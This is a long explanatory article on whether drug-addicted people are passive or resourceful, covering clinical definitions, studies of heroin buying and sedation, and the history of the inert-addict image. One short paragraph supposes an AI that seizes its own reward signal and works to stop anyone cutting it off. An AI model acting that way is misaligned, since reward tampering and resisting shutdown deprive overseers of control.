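# Passivity and resourceful supply-seeking in human drug addiction

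## Addiction, drug-seeking and the meanings of "passive"

Drug addiction is a condition in which a person keeps taking a drug despite the harm it does and has great difficulty stopping. It can develop with alcohol, nicotine, cocaine and many other substances. Opioids, which include heroin, morphine, methadone and fentanyl, are the classic case. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2026) estimates that around 61 million people used opioids non-medically in 2023.

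Popular accounts of addiction sometimes show the addict lying on the sofa, sedated, unwashed and indifferent to everything, and sometimes show the addict raising money, looking for a seller and hiding the drug use from family and police. Both descriptions have some basis in fact, and they conflict less than they seem to, because calling someone "passive" can mean several different things.

### The clinical terms

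Clinicians mostly speak of dependence. WHO's *Opioid overdose* (2025) describes opioid dependence as a disorder in regulating use, with a strong internal drive to take the drug. This drive appears as poor control over use, growing priority of the drug over other activities, and continued use despite harm. The body may also adapt to the drug. Under ICD-11, the current edition of WHO's International Classification of Diseases, a diagnosis requires at least two of three features. *Alcohol and Substance Use Disorders Diagnostic Criteria Changes and Innovations in ICD-11* (Matone, Gandin and colleagues, 2022) lists these as impaired control, increasing priority and signs of bodily adaptation. A patient whose body has adapted to prescribed morphine, but who controls the use and puts other things first, does not qualify because only one feature is present.

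Most people who use drugs do not have a drug use disorder. By WHO figures, about 296 million people used drugs at least once in 2021, and 39.5 million, or about 13%, were living with a disorder. Even some heroin users do not have one. In *Exploring user perceptions of occasional and controlled heroin use*, McSweeney and Turnbull set out to re-interview a group that included people who felt able to regulate their use so that it caused them few problems.

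Tolerance means that a person needs larger doses to get the same effect. It develops with sustained use of prescribed or illicit opioids, alongside physical dependence, in which the body has adjusted to the drug and functions badly without it. Withdrawal follows when the drug wears off. *Treating Opioid Use Disorder and Opioid Withdrawal in the Context of Fentanyl* (Martinez, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) lists anxiety, restlessness, insomnia, vomiting, diarrhoea, bone and muscle pain, sweating and a racing heart as symptoms. The acute illness typically peaks within a few days and passes within two weeks, though low mood, bad sleep and craving can last for months. It starts and clears faster after heroin than after methadone, which acts for longer. People generally start using opioids for euphoria or pain relief, but many say they continue, whatever the consequences, to avoid withdrawal.

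Withdrawal typically has the opposite features to intoxication, according to the glossary in WHO's *Guidelines for the Identification and Management of Substance Use* (2014). A sedating drug should therefore cause agitation when it wears off. Someone nodding in a chair in the evening may be pacing the room the next morning, so a visitor's impression will depend on when they visit.

Craving has no universally agreed definition, according to the review *Craving in Opioid Use Disorder*. The review takes one from the literature, which describes craving as an intrusive, overwhelming desire for the drug that combines the memory of its pleasures with a negative emotional state. DSM-5, the diagnostic manual of the American Psychiatric Association, includes craving as one of its eleven criteria. The ICD-11 wording, reproduced in *Opioid dependence* by the French medical catalogue CISMeF, mentions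 an urge or craving only as a frequent accompaniment, and clinicians do not count it among the three features. There is a case for that caution, because people can crave a drug without using it and use it without craving it, as *The Role of Habits and Motivation in Human Drug Addiction* (Sjoerds, Luigjes and colleagues, 2014) points out.

Relapse is a return to drug use after a period of abstinence. People who have become abstinent are no longer physically dependent but remain particularly vulnerable to relapse, according to *Acute pain management in patients with drug dependence syndrome*. This vulnerability is partly learned. Everitt (2014), in *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories*, describes how sights and settings that a person associates with a drug can trigger craving long into abstinence. Escape from withdrawal therefore cannot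 fully explain why people seek drugs, since some do so long after acute withdrawal has passed.

Someone dependent on heroin goes through this cycle daily, obtaining a dose, taking it, feeling its effects for some hours, running out, beginning to feel ill and having to obtain another. In the survey described in *SMOKE IT! Promoting a change of opiate consumption pattern*, respondents who injected heroin did so 3.4 times a day on average. How often people inject also depends on supply. In the interviews for *Drug preparation, injection, and sharing practices in Tajikistan*, participants said that people injected only once or twice a day when they could find little heroin. Many said that when there was plenty, most people would use all of it in a day or two, injecting as often as every two or three hours. This is evidence against any account on which dependent people consistently plan ahead.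 But it does not show how they would behave with a guaranteed supply, because these were brief periods of plenty in an unreliable market.

### Seeking and taking

Drug-seeking is everything a person does to obtain the drug, while drug-taking is consuming it. A case from Boston shows how much drug-seeking can involve.

In late 1992, for *Measuring Heroin Availability*, Rocheleau and Kleiman (1993) recruited 32 people who were using heroin. Each week for eight weeks, interviewers asked them to describe their latest purchase step by step. One 35-year-old man left a bank with his money at 12:10. He knew of no phone in that district where a dealer could call him back, so he took a bus and then a train downtown, called from a phone outside a department store, and waited. The phone rang at 1:15. He then travelled fifteen minutes to a station, where the dealer was waiting in a shop. By then he had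 spent about 80 minutes seeking the drug and had not yet taken anything.

His trip was longer than most. The average search lasted 48 minutes and the median 39, counting from when the buyer had the money and had decided to buy. Travel took up about 39 percent of the time, waiting for the seller 41 percent, and making contact and closing the deal the rest. Some people spent no time searching because a seller walked up to them, while others searched at length and got nothing. The users and field researchers the team consulted beforehand had expected the times to be negligible.

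The numbers are rough. They depend on what people remembered, though the team handed out digital watches to help. One interviewer was found to have invented interviews, and the researchers discarded thirteen of them, leaving 218. The participants were also experienced buyers, and newcomers would probably have taken longer. More importantly, the researchers measured time only from when a person had the money, not the time spent raising it, so 48 minutes is best read as a minimum for the drug-seeking involved in a typical purchase.

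Laboratory researchers build the same separation between seeking and taking into their equipment. *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours* describes a version in which a rat at first has access only to a "seeking" lever, which delivers no cocaine. The first press starts an unpredictable interval, and the experimenters raise the setting for that interval from 2 to 120 seconds over training. The first press after the interval ends withdraws the seeking lever and brings out a "taking" lever, which delivers the drug when pressed once. The experimenters can therefore change the conditions of seeking without changing those of taking.

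Drug-seeking and drug-taking seem to depend on partly different brain regions. Everitt reports that damage to either of two connected regions, the basolateral amygdala and the core of the nucleus accumbens, impaired rats in learning to work for delayed cocaine when only drug-associated signals sustained their effort. The same damage did not impair their taking of cocaine when each press brought an infusion, so an experimenter who measured only taking would have missed the impairment. Similarly, an acquaintance who met the man from Boston only after he had used would know very little about what he had done that afternoon.

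### Four claims in one word

Someone who calls addicts passive may mean any of the following:

1. They are sedated while intoxicated.
2. They neglect aims other than the drug.
3. They have retreated from social life.
4. They would do nothing more if the drug were assured.

Opioids sedate people, but it is less clear how much of the day they spend sedated. In a small study, *Humoral Dysregulation Associated with Increased Systemic Inflammation among Injection Heroin Users*, 44 percent of the people who injected heroin said they had been intoxicated for most of the day on more than half of the past ninety days. But 89 percent of them had also injected cocaine, a stimulant, in the past month, so "intoxicated" cannot simply mean drowsy. Martinez and colleagues also note that patients who use illicit fentanyl report adding stimulants to offset its heavy sedative effect.

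Neglect, in the sense of giving other things lower priority, is close to being part of the definition of dependence. The 2014 WHO glossary describes drug use taking on a much higher priority than behaviours that "once had greater value". A participant in *Explanatory models of illicit drug use in adolescents*, a study from India, said that he used from first thing in the morning and sometimes did not even brush his teeth. A person can neglect nearly everything else and still be very busy. One of the DSM-5 criteria that CDC (2022), the United States public health agency, lists for opioid use disorder is spending a great deal of time obtaining the opioid, using it or recovering from it. Someone could meet that criterion by spending all day in bed recovering or by travelling back and forth across the city to buy the drug. The diagnosis also does not show how badly the rest of a person's life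 is going, and WHO's *Nomenclature and classification of drug- and alcohol-related problems* (1981) stressed the need to distinguish dependence from drug-related disability.

Testimony differs on whether addicted people retreat from social life. Tam Stewart, quoted in Recovery Stories' *Journeys, Part 2*, describes a life with no meals out and no pub, in which one sees other people only when buying and it would be "a joke" to call them friends. *Variations in the Accomplishment of Persistent Heroin Use in Wales* refers to earlier fieldwork that found status, identity and camaraderie among the rewards of heroin use. These accounts may come from different people, or from different stages of the same life. In both, a user has to keep up contacts and judge which of them to trust, even if the only ones left are sellers and fellow buyers.

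Most people who are addicted to a drug never have an assured supply, so their everyday behavior cannot show whether they would do nothing more if they had one. An observer can see a person nod off or miss an appointment, but can see how that person behaves with a guaranteed supply only if someone provides it.

*Social Behavior Public Policy and Nonharmful Drug Use* describes a study, published in 1969, in which the sociologist John O'Donnell surveyed the 266 people dependent on narcotics whom he could locate in Kentucky. More than nine-tenths of the men who received their drugs legally were working effectively at established occupations, and people's work typically improved after they secured a stable source. The men with a legal supply depended on sedating drugs and may well have been drowsy after a dose, but they were not passive in the sense of doing nothing more once they had the drug.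 The survey does not establish that legal access helped them work, since a man with a steady job may have found it easier to get a legal supply.

Writers on artificial agents have taken up the same contrast, because a machine that seized control of its own reward signal ("wireheading") somewhat resembles an addict with an endless supply. The machine might sit idle like an inert addict, or it might work hard, like a resourceful one, to stop anyone from cutting off the signal.

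### What counts as resourcefulness

"Resourceful" needs to be defined as carefully as "passive". Otherwise it could be applied to any active person, as praise or blame. It is better to define it by signs that an observer can check without knowing what the person feels. Five signs are enough: planning ahead, finding new solutions to new obstacles, concealment, accepting risk, and persistence after failure.

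Most of the participants Rocheleau and Kleiman interviewed had connections with two or more dealers, although they generally relied on one. The extra connections look like planning ahead for times when that dealer couldn't supply them, though the participants may simply have happened to meet more than one dealer.

New solutions to new obstacles are stronger evidence of planning. A person who walks to the same corner every morning to buy drugs may be planning or following a routine, and an observer cannot tell which until the seller is missing and the person has to respond. Psychologists make a more exact version of this distinction, between habit and goal-directed action. In Boston, new users who had trouble buying heroin often solved the problem by getting experienced users to buy it for them.

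Concealment means hiding the purchase, the use or the purpose from somebody who would interfere. The Boston team also tried to gauge drug availability by watching dealing locations, but this worked less well than interviews because the trade stayed out of sight in most areas, and sellers must have done some of the hiding.

A person accepts a risk only if they know of the danger and go ahead anyway. Rocheleau and Kleiman count the risks of arrest, mugging and overdose, and the drug's uncertain quality, as parts of its "effective price", along with money and search time. People who take a drug unknowingly have not accepted its risks. WHO reports that many people who test positive for fentanyl do not realise they took it, because dealers may add it to heroin or press it into counterfeit tablets.

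Persistence after failure is easy to confuse with persistence despite harm, which is already part of the definition of dependence. Injecting again into an infected arm is persistence despite harm, and it takes no ingenuity. Calling another dealer when the usual one has not turned up is persistence after failure. A person may show only some of the five marks, and none of them requires conduct that is wise or good for anyone. The people whom the Tajik participants described, who used up a plentiful supply within two days, may have been very good at finding heroin, although they were not good at making it last.

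## Where the picture of the inert addict comes from

The oldest familiar picture of the inert addict comes from a short episode in book 9 of Homer's *Odyssey*. Odysseus, on his way home from Troy, lands in an unknown country and sends three men to find out who lives there. The inhabitants mean them no harm and give them lotus to eat. Anyone who tastes it no longer wants to report back or go home, only to stay and eat more. Odysseus drags the weeping men back to the ships, ties them up under the benches and orders the rest of the crew aboard before anyone else can try it.

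Homer doesn't mention sleep or stupor in the Lotus-eaters episode. The men no longer want to go home. They want to stay and eat lotus, and they care enough about this to weep when Odysseus takes them away. Their hosts give them the lotus, so we can't tell from the story whether they would have gone looking for more if the hosts had stopped.

The drowsiness comes mainly from Alfred Tennyson. In his poem *The Lotos-eaters*, published in the early 1830s and heavily revised in 1842, the sailors reach a land where it "seemed always afternoon", and a man who has eaten the lotus looks asleep although he is awake. But these sailors still remember home. They talk about their wives and sons, and they argue that they should stay because the war and the rowing have worn them out, their sons have inherited by now, and their return would only cause trouble. Some of these reasons might persuade a tired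 man who had eaten no lotus. In the version in Tennyson's *Poems* of 1833, the sailors vow to stay "till the Lotos fail". Tennyson later cut that ending, which contained the only hint that the supply might run out, and instead compared the sailors to gods who lie beside their nectar and ignore the famines and wars below.

### De Quincey's two accounts

Thomas De Quincey, an English essayist, took opium as laudanum, a solution in alcohol. Readers remember his *Confessions of an English Opium-Eater* (1821) largely for the miseries it describes, but in it he also flatly denies that opium makes people inert.

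De Quincey reports that in his early years opium stimulated him for more than eight hours, so a user who timed the dose well could sleep through the sluggish part. Between 1804 and 1812 he seldom took it more than once in three weeks, and he fixed the date beforehand, often to suit the opera. On other Saturday nights he took opium and walked for miles through the London markets, joining poor families as they discussed the price of bread and onions, and getting lost in alleys on the way home. He contrasts himself with the Turkish opium-eaters in popular pictures, who supposedly sat on logs like statues, so the inert user was already a foreign stereotype. He offers his own evenings as a test of how far opium could stupefy an Englishman. He concedes that in later years, when he no longer forced himself into company, he more than once sat at an open window from sunset to sunrise without moving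 or wishing to move.

The second account covers about four years of heavy use. For nearly two of those years De Quincey read only one book, David Ricardo's work on political economy. It excited him so much that he dictated a treatise. A provincial press hired an extra compositor and advertised the treatise twice, but De Quincey could not write the preface and dedication, and he abandoned it. He left letters unanswered on his table for weeks or months. Without "M.", his wife Margaret, he would have kept no record of his bills.

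De Quincey describes nearly the reverse of Homer's story. Homer's sailors could have rowed home but no longer wanted to. De Quincey writes that the opium-eater "loses none of his moral sensibilities or aspirations" but loses the power even to attempt what he wants to do. Both would look idle to an observer.

His testimony has limits. It is one man's memoir, written partly from undated notes and partly from memory, and some of the misery may have been withdrawal, since he had made innumerable attempts to cut down. He also had no trouble getting the drug, so he could leave his letters unanswered for months and still have his opium. He suggests that anyone painting his portrait should include a quart of laudanum, and shops in Britain could sell drugs with practically no restriction until 1868, according to The Victorian Web.

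### The London opium den

By the 1860s journalists were describing inert opium users in the East End of London. In May 1866 *All the Year Round*, a weekly edited by Charles Dickens, printed Joseph Charles Parkinson's *Lazarus, Lotus-Eating*. Parkinson set out to trace a Chinese beggar to his lodgings and ended up, with a police sergeant, in a house in Bluegate Fields where an old man called Yahee prepared opium for smokers. A policeman had told him to expect half a dozen men to a bed, sleeping like dormice. Some of the people there were too stupefied to speak. Parkinson visited four times, found Yahee in a stupor each time, and compared him to a mummy.

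The article also has a good deal about what these people did when they weren't smoking. Parkinson learned that some customers swept crossings, worked in tea-shops, hawked goods or begged. One lodger was a ship's cook who could not find a ship. Yahee had lived in the house for more than twenty years. He cooked and cleaned for his boarders, prepared the opium by a secret method, and after smoking and singing all night went out to buy fish and rice. Everyone Parkinson asked, including the police, thought he was a good manager and a shrewd dealer.

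Parkinson found this mysterious. The hour probably explains part of it, since he had gone late in the evening, knowing that the smoking seldom peaked before eleven. He would have seen something different if he had followed the customers to work the next morning. Recent pictures of people slumped in the street also show them at only one moment of the day.

The scene soon became a stock one. James Greenwood wrote in *An Opium Smoke in Tiger Bay* that he need say little about the district because other writers had described it so often. Dickens opened *The Mystery of Edwin Drood* (1870) in a den, with a woman who has smoked so much opium that she has come to look Chinese. Yet there were few real dens. *We Are About to Enter Satan's Stronghold*, a 2025 article in the *Journal of Urban History*, traces how the country's fears about its Chinese residents came to centre on two houses near the docks.

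Those fears were about foreigners at least as much as about opium. The London Museum's *Limehouse* describes the later Chinese quarter as a focus of sensationalised anxiety over Chinese migration. In the South China Morning Post's *Once upon a time in Chinatown*, a local heritage officer recalls that the travel agent Thomas Cook ran bus tours so that people could stare at the residents. English families had been taking opium at home for generations, but no one visited them to write about it.

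American writers had a similar choice of subjects. *The Opium Habit*, a book published in the years after the Civil War, lists among the country's opium-eaters professional and literary men, women who had to work beyond their strength, maimed soldiers, and wives and mothers of the dead. Many of these people were in pain or overworked, so they fit poorly with the image of the idle, dreamy addict. Lawmakers acted first against opium dens, which San Francisco banned in 1875 amid complaints that white men and women were visiting the Chinese-run houses.

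### Did opium make China inert?

Missionaries applied the picture to the whole of China. One claimed that opium held "hundreds of millions of people" in slavery, and George Lay of the British and Foreign Bible Society described the typical smoker as having shrivelled limbs, a tottering walk and a feeble voice. The historian Frank Dikötter quotes both men to disagree with them. In his 2003 inaugural lecture, *Patient Zero*, he argued that most Chinese smokers used opium moderately, socially or as medicine, and came to little harm. Richard Newman had already presented much of this argument in *Opium Smoking in Late Imperial China* (1995).

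Several kinds of evidence support them. A doctor in Shanghai reported in the 1890s that nearly all grown men smoked opium if one counted those who took a pipe at a wedding or festival, but that habitual smokers were very rare. A British consul on the island of Hainan wrote that nearly everyone there used opium and that the peasants he met were all healthy and energetic. Regular smokers usually settled at a steady amount, often seven to fifteen pipes a day. Dikötter says that most smokers in Canton halved their consumption when the price soared in the late 1930s. The novelist Somerset Maugham expected an opium house he visited in China to be sinister, but found an old man with a newspaper, two friends chatting and a family with a child.

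Festival smokers tell us little about dependence, however. Someone who smokes opium twice a year isn't dependent on it, so it's unsurprising that he goes to work. Dikötter's description of the Heng Lak Hung, a Bangkok opium house of the 1950s, is more relevant. The house had 5,000 permanent boarders, who left for work in the morning, came back in the evening, smoked for a couple of hours and fell asleep on the floor of their cubicles. Bed, food and opium together cost less than half a day's pay. A visitor at ten at night would have seen thousands of sedated men, nearly all of whom had worked that day. Even here there is a selection effect, because a smoker who could no longer earn money couldn't afford to stay.

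By Dikötter's figures, the opium that most Chinese smokers used contained 3 or 4 per cent morphine, compared with 10 to 15 per cent in the Turkish opium that England imported, and smoking wasted 80 to 90 per cent of the active compound. Moderate smoking at such low doses is therefore limited evidence about people who inject heroin several times a day.

The witnesses' possible bias is a further difficulty. Much of the testimony comes from British consular files, the Government of India and a Royal Commission of the 1890s, and India was exporting the opium and drawing revenue from it. Officials therefore had a motive to find smokers contented, while missionaries had one to find them enslaved by the drug. The consul in Hainan may still have been right about the peasants he saw, but more testimony from people with nothing at stake would help.

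Most scholars now think earlier accounts grossly exaggerated China's drug problem, according to a 2005 review in *The China Quarterly* of *Narcotic Culture*, the 2004 book by Dikötter, Lars Laamann and Zhou Xun. The review says the book goes well beyond that consensus, above all in blaming prohibition for the worst of the damage. Dikötter's lecture makes a similarly bold claim about health, that opium has hardly any ill effect except mild constipation. Newman is more guarded. He accepts that smoking produced some addicts and left some of them in a pitiable state, and denies only that they should be the first people who come to mind.

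One of Newman's own examples comes close to the lotus-eater. A young man in Soochow smoked 60 mace of opium a day, roughly half a pound, and employed two servants to keep his pipes filled. He soon died. Anyone that inactive needs other people to supply him, and few smokers could afford that.

### Who wanted the image

According to Florence Bretelle-Establet's 2005 review of *Narcotic Culture*, missionaries, Western doctors and Chinese reformers spread the picture of the helpless opium smoker in the 1880s and 1890s. Missionaries had disagreed about opium until the 1880s, when they united against it, partly because they believed it left smokers too passive to receive the gospel. Western doctors in China wanted to control who could prescribe the drug, and new theories of addiction let them present the smoker as an invalid whom only they could treat. From 1895, Chinese reformers described opium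 as a foreign poison that sapped the national will and treated it, like bound feet, as a symbol of the country's weakness.

These groups needed the smoker to represent different things, and the resulting figure was inconsistent. According to Bretelle-Establet, Chinese campaigners portrayed him as a weakling and a slave to his habit, but also as a thief and a brawler. A man too weak to leave his couch would struggle to steal, so the portrait makes sense only as a list of traits the campaigners didn't want the nation to have.

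Their interest in the claim helps explain why smokers who went to work appear so rarely in their writing. It doesn't prove the image false, since people with an interest in a claim are sometimes right.

### From personality type to "retreatist"

In the twentieth century, psychiatrists and psychologists began to describe the inert addict in clinical terms. Lawrence Kolb, a psychiatrist in the United States Public Health Service, published an influential classification in 1925 that separated people whom medical treatment had made dependent from pleasure-seekers, neurotics, habitual criminals and heavy drinkers. But he also held that large doses of opiates turned violent drunkards into harmless idlers. By the 1950s some psychologists attributed the passivity to the person rather than the drug. In *Drug Addiction* (1958), David Ausubel described a type of addict who had never taken on adult goals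 such as steady work and a household, and who was passive and dependent before he ever used drugs.

Psychiatrists met many of these patients in prisons and in the federal hospital at Lexington, Kentucky. These are bad places to study resourcefulness. A patient on a locked ward has no chance to look for a dealer or raise money, and if he did get hold of a drug, he would hide it from his doctor.

Sociologists put the cause in society instead. Robert Merton's *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938) classifies people by whether they accept their society's goals and whether they accept its approved means of reaching them. An "innovator", such as a professional thief, wants money but ignores the approved means of getting it. A "retreatist" has given up both the goals and the means, and Merton put tramps, chronic drunkards and drug addicts in this group. Richard Cloward and Lloyd Ohlin built on the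 idea in *Delinquency and Opportunity* (1960). They pointed out that crime also takes contacts and skill, so a person can fail at it too. They called someone who has failed at both lawful and criminal careers a "double failure", and thought such a person especially likely to turn to drugs.

Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. American society urges everyone to succeed, and above all to make money, but gives many people no lawful way of doing it.
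2. Some of these people cannot succeed through crime either. Merton thought that their own scruples held them back, and Cloward and Ohlin added that many lacked the opportunity or the ability.
3. After failing both ways, some stop wanting success, and drugs make the defeat easier to bear.
4. A person who has given up on success has also given up on effort.

Cloward and Ohlin did not expect every double failure to use drugs, since many young men lower their hopes and settle for an ordinary working life. Their theory is weakest where it infers that people who give up on conventional success also give up on effort. Street researchers later disputed this, most famously Edward Preble and John Casey, whose 1969 study of New York heroin users portrayed them as busy all day. This objection also weakens the idea of double failure, because a man who steals enough to buy heroin every day has found an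 illegal living of a sort, though he may be a failure by the standards of professional thieves.

Cloward and Ohlin drew on Harold Finestone's *Cats, Kicks and Color* (1957), a study of young Black heroin users in Chicago that gave reason to doubt their theory. Finestone's "cat" despised regular jobs, which broadly fits the retreatist, but he also prided himself on his "hustle", the ways he got money without a job.

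The theory leaves out the price of the drug. Homer's sailors ate the lotus for free and De Quincey could send out for laudanum, so they could withdraw from ordinary life without losing their supply. A heroin user in an American city in the 1950s had to keep paying a criminal seller. The old picture might well be right that he had given up on a career, stopped answering letters and spent part of each evening half asleep, but he still needed money the next morning.

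## How sedating and activating drugs change behaviour

Sedation is the easiest aspect of passivity to check, because an observer can count how often a person's eyes are closed. Researchers at the federal hospital in Lexington did this in the early 1960s, on a ward where staff supplied the heroin.

### The nod

Opioid users call the drowsiness "the nod" or, in Britain, "gouching". The eyes close and the head often drops to the chest, sometimes in the middle of a conversation, but the person is easy to rouse.

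Five prisoners with long histories of opioid addiction volunteered for the experiment described in *Effect of a cycle of addiction to intravenous heroin* (1964). Staff injected them four times a day, first with a placebo for 28 days (apart from one test dose of heroin) and then with heroin for 61 days. Neither the men nor the observers knew which drug the men were getting. The daily heroin dose rose from about 10 mg to 96 mg by the eighteenth day and stayed there. On weekday evenings the men watched television for an hour while an observer behind a one-way window checked every two minutes whose eyes were closed. Three men nodded significantly more on heroin than on placebo, a fourth nodded somewhat more, and the fifth slightly less.

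The television hour began more than four hours after an injection, so the nod was not confined to the first minutes after a dose. Yet the men did no worse on heroin in a test of attention that they took only one hour after an injection. For about 12 minutes, they searched a page of random numbers and crossed out two specified numbers, each only when a particular kind of number came next. When the researchers warned them in the eighth week that they would be timed, they got through an average of 37 lines, compared with 29 in the same time a week earlier.

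*Effects of addiction to intravenous heroin on patterns of physical activity* (Fraser, Jones and colleagues, 1963) had reported much the same in five other prisoners. After some weeks on heroin, these men avoided company and lay on their beds with their eyes closed, often with the radio on, usually nodding rather than sleeping. They could still follow a moving target as well as before. The researchers concluded that heroin had made the men less responsive to their surroundings, not less capable. That seems right, though the men had little to respond to on a prison ward.

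### Dose and tolerance

Opioids can make an animal more active as well as sedate it. *A Psychomotor Stimulant Theory of Addiction* (Wise and Bozarth, 1987) reviews experiments in which low doses increased movement and high doses suppressed it. After a large dose, an animal is briefly active while its body absorbs the drug, then sedated, then active again as the drug breaks down. Opioids suppress movement mainly by acting on a site in the brainstem, and increase it by stimulating midbrain cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement and reward.

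Animals become tolerant to the sedation but not to the stimulation, so the same dose leaves them more active after several repetitions. By contrast, heroin made the prisoners studied by Fraser and colleagues more active for three or four days and less active after that, probably because their dose rose nearly tenfold over the same weeks, too fast for tolerance to keep up. In the 1964 experiment, which used the same schedule, nodding usually peaked after about a month and then eased somewhat while the dose stayed constant, which looks like tolerance to sedation.

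The review *Sleep abnormalities associated with alcohol, cannabis, cocaine, and opiate use* reports that people on a stable opioid dose stop feeling sedated within two or three days. The nodding at Lexington took much longer to fade. The review also cites studies in which some patients on a stable dose remained less alert and reacted more slowly. A man who no longer feels drowsy may still close his eyes in front of the television, and the review suggests that researchers may disagree because they define sedation differently.

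Users also become tolerant to the pleasure. *Changes in the development of opioid tolerance on re-exposure* (Kesten, Holder and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways this can happen. The brain's opioid receptors may respond less to each dose, or the person's mood between doses may sink, so that the same lift leaves them at a lower point than before. The researchers interviewed 20 people in Bristol who had used heroin. Many said that after long use the high disappeared and they took the drug to feel normal. One compared it to a hot bath that no longer feels hot after a minute or two. An experienced user who has just injected may therefore feel well enough to go out, without being blissful or asleep.

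### Twenty-four hours on heroin

The 1964 experiment also supplies the best basis for a timeline, because staff recorded every half hour, day and night, whether each man was asleep, lying on his bed or off the ward. Subtracting one average from another gives the following day:

| | On placebo | On heroin |
|---|---|---|
| Asleep | 6.5 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Awake, lying on the bed | 3.3 hours | 4.1 hours |
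| Up, on the ward | 11.7 hours | 10.9 hours |
| Off the ward | 2.5 hours | 1.9 hours |

On heroin, the men spent an average of 1.4 more hours a day in bed. Individual changes ranged from 3.8 hours more to 0.8 hours less, and with only five men the average differences were not statistically significant. Even at a dose of nearly 100 mg, their days looked ordinary, with almost thirteen hours out of bed.

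The table doesn't show exactly how long the men were drowsy. They would have spent some of the 4.1 hours awake in bed reading or resting, since they spent 3.3 hours awake in bed without heroin, and they did some of their nodding in a chair. Four hours a day is a reasonable rough estimate of their drowsy time, though it may be too high.

The ward figures also provide little evidence about the hours approaching withdrawal, because staff brought the next dose whether or not anyone had sought it. Outside the ward, heroin users typically alternate between "high" and "sick" several times a day, according to *how methadone works*, published by AATOD, the association of American opioid treatment programmes.

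Suppose someone outside sleeps for seven hours and injects four times a day, close to the average of 3.4 in the survey mentioned earlier. He injects when he wakes at 7:00 am, at about 12:40 pm and 6:20 pm, and at midnight before going to sleep. If he starts to feel ill an hour before each of the three later doses, he spends roughly seven hours asleep, four drowsy, ten functioning and three approaching withdrawal. The one-hour warning is an assumption and would vary between people. Participants in Kesten and colleagues' study said that withdrawal came on sooner as their tolerance rose. If a seller turned up two hours late, the man would also spend two more hours ill and two fewer functioning. The longest gap between doses is overnight, so he would be closest to withdrawal when he woke, with the whole day's supply still to find.

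### Shorter and longer-acting opioids

Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that has replaced heroin in much of the American market, wears off faster than heroin after a single dose. Someone who relies on a short-acting opioid should therefore be drowsy for less time after each dose and have to look for the next one more often. For example, a person would need eight doses a day if each held off withdrawal for three hours, but only four if each lasted six. Street fentanyl usually contains other substances, though, so the drowsiness that passers-by see may last much longer than the fentanyl's effects.

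One dose of methadone prevents withdrawal for 24 to 36 hours, according to Kleber (2008), so a patient can take it once a day and avoid the cycle of highs and lows. Whether it sedates the patient depends partly on how the clinic introduces it. Dole and Nyswander (1967), in *Heroin Addiction*, started patients on 10 to 20 mg a day and raised the dose to 80 to 120 mg over four to six weeks to avoid narcotic effects. Most patients who had been in the programme for six months were working or studying, so they were probably not heavily sedated.

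Holding a job doesn't show that a patient's reaction time is normal, however, and Dole and Nyswander had turned away applicants with psychosis, serious illness or a disabling addiction to alcohol or barbiturates. The sleep review describes some daytime drowsiness early in methadone treatment. Its findings on alertness and reaction time in patients on stable opioid doses are mixed, which is a reason for caution about methadone too. Most stable patients are probably awake and competent all day, while some remain a little slow.

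### Sedatives in the fentanyl supply

Since about 2022, veterinary sedatives that are not opioids have also contributed to the drowsiness people see on some American streets, as dealers' fentanyl has increasingly contained them. Xylazine was the first to spread widely. According to *Biochemical Identification and Clinical Description of Medetomidine Exposure*, up to 99 percent of Philadelphia's fentanyl samples contained it in 2023, and users called the mixture "tranq". Medetomidine then overtook it. *Responding to medetomidine in Philadelphia* (Warrick-Stone, Simpson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of the city's fentanyl samples containing medetomidine rose from 29 percent in May 2024 to 87 percent that November. The newer mixture is called "demon".

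Medetomidine causes sedation by reducing the release of norepinephrine, a chemical that keeps people alert. Opioids cause sedation by a different route, so years of heroin use should give little protection against medetomidine. It is stronger than xylazine and lasts longer, according to *A Review of Alpha‑2 Adrenergic Agents Implicated in Opioid Use Disorder*, and laboratories have found it in 12 states and two Canadian provinces. Doctors treating overdoses involving it have described slow heartbeats, low blood pressure and prolonged sedation.

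These figures come from drug samples and hospital patients, not from observing users on the street, so they don't measure how much longer an ordinary user now spends slumped on the pavement. But a long-acting sedative in most of a city's fentanyl would probably make its users look more inert than heroin users did, and many of them never chose to take the sedative. A recent video of a motionless person in Philadelphia is therefore weak evidence about what opioids do, and even weaker evidence about the person's character.

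*Severe Medetomidine Withdrawal Syndrome in Patients Using Illegally Manufactured Opioids* (Ostrowski, Tamama and colleagues, 2025) describes 23 patients in Pittsburgh who were withdrawing from the mixture, all with severe overactivity of the nerves that control heart rate and blood pressure. Most needed intensive care. In a Philadelphia series of 175 patients that Warrick-Stone and colleagues cite, more than 90 percent went to an intensive care unit. Hospitals see the worst cases, so these proportions don't apply to everyone who uses the drug.

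The change can also be very fast. In November 2025, a meeting of Philadelphia clinicians discussed a case based on a real patient, with some details changed. A young woman arrived after an overdose with a heart rate of 46, and within two hours it was 134 and she could not stop vomiting. The panel also warned that some people in severe withdrawal become quiet and confused and barely move, and that the usual scoring system for opioid withdrawal seemed to underestimate how ill they were. A passer-by could easily mistake their withdrawal for intoxication.

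### Alcohol, benzodiazepines and stimulants

Alcohol and benzodiazepines (tranquillisers such as diazepam, sold as Valium) have the same double effect as opioids. Wise and Bozarth cite animal studies in which low doses of either increased movement and high doses reduced it. This is one reason a drinker can be noisy early in the evening and asleep later. Animals also become tolerant to the sedation from benzodiazepines but not to the stimulation. Alcohol withdrawal, like opioid withdrawal, leaves the nervous system overexcited.

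Cocaine and methamphetamine are stimulants. Nerve cells normally take dopamine back up soon after releasing it. Cocaine slows this reuptake, while amphetamine, a close relative of methamphetamine, both slows it and increases dopamine release. The review *Functional neuroanatomy of dopaminergic arousal systems* notes that these drugs most visibly increase movement in rodents, whereas their most striking effect in humans is wakefulness. They also improve human performance on simple tasks such as reacting quickly or keeping watch.

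Stimulant withdrawal leaves the nervous system underactive, so someone dependent on cocaine is most likely to look inert when the drug has worn off, whereas someone dependent on heroin is most likely to be restless at that point. Some drugs do sedate people at some doses, but the general claim that addicts are sedated is wrong for stimulants.

### Do all addictive drugs activate?

Wise and Bozarth argued that all addictive drugs, including those that doctors class as depressants, have some stimulant action and that this action makes them addictive. They proposed that these stimulant actions share a brain mechanism, which involves dopamine, and that the same mechanism produces positive reinforcement, the process by which a reward makes an animal more likely to repeat what it has just done.

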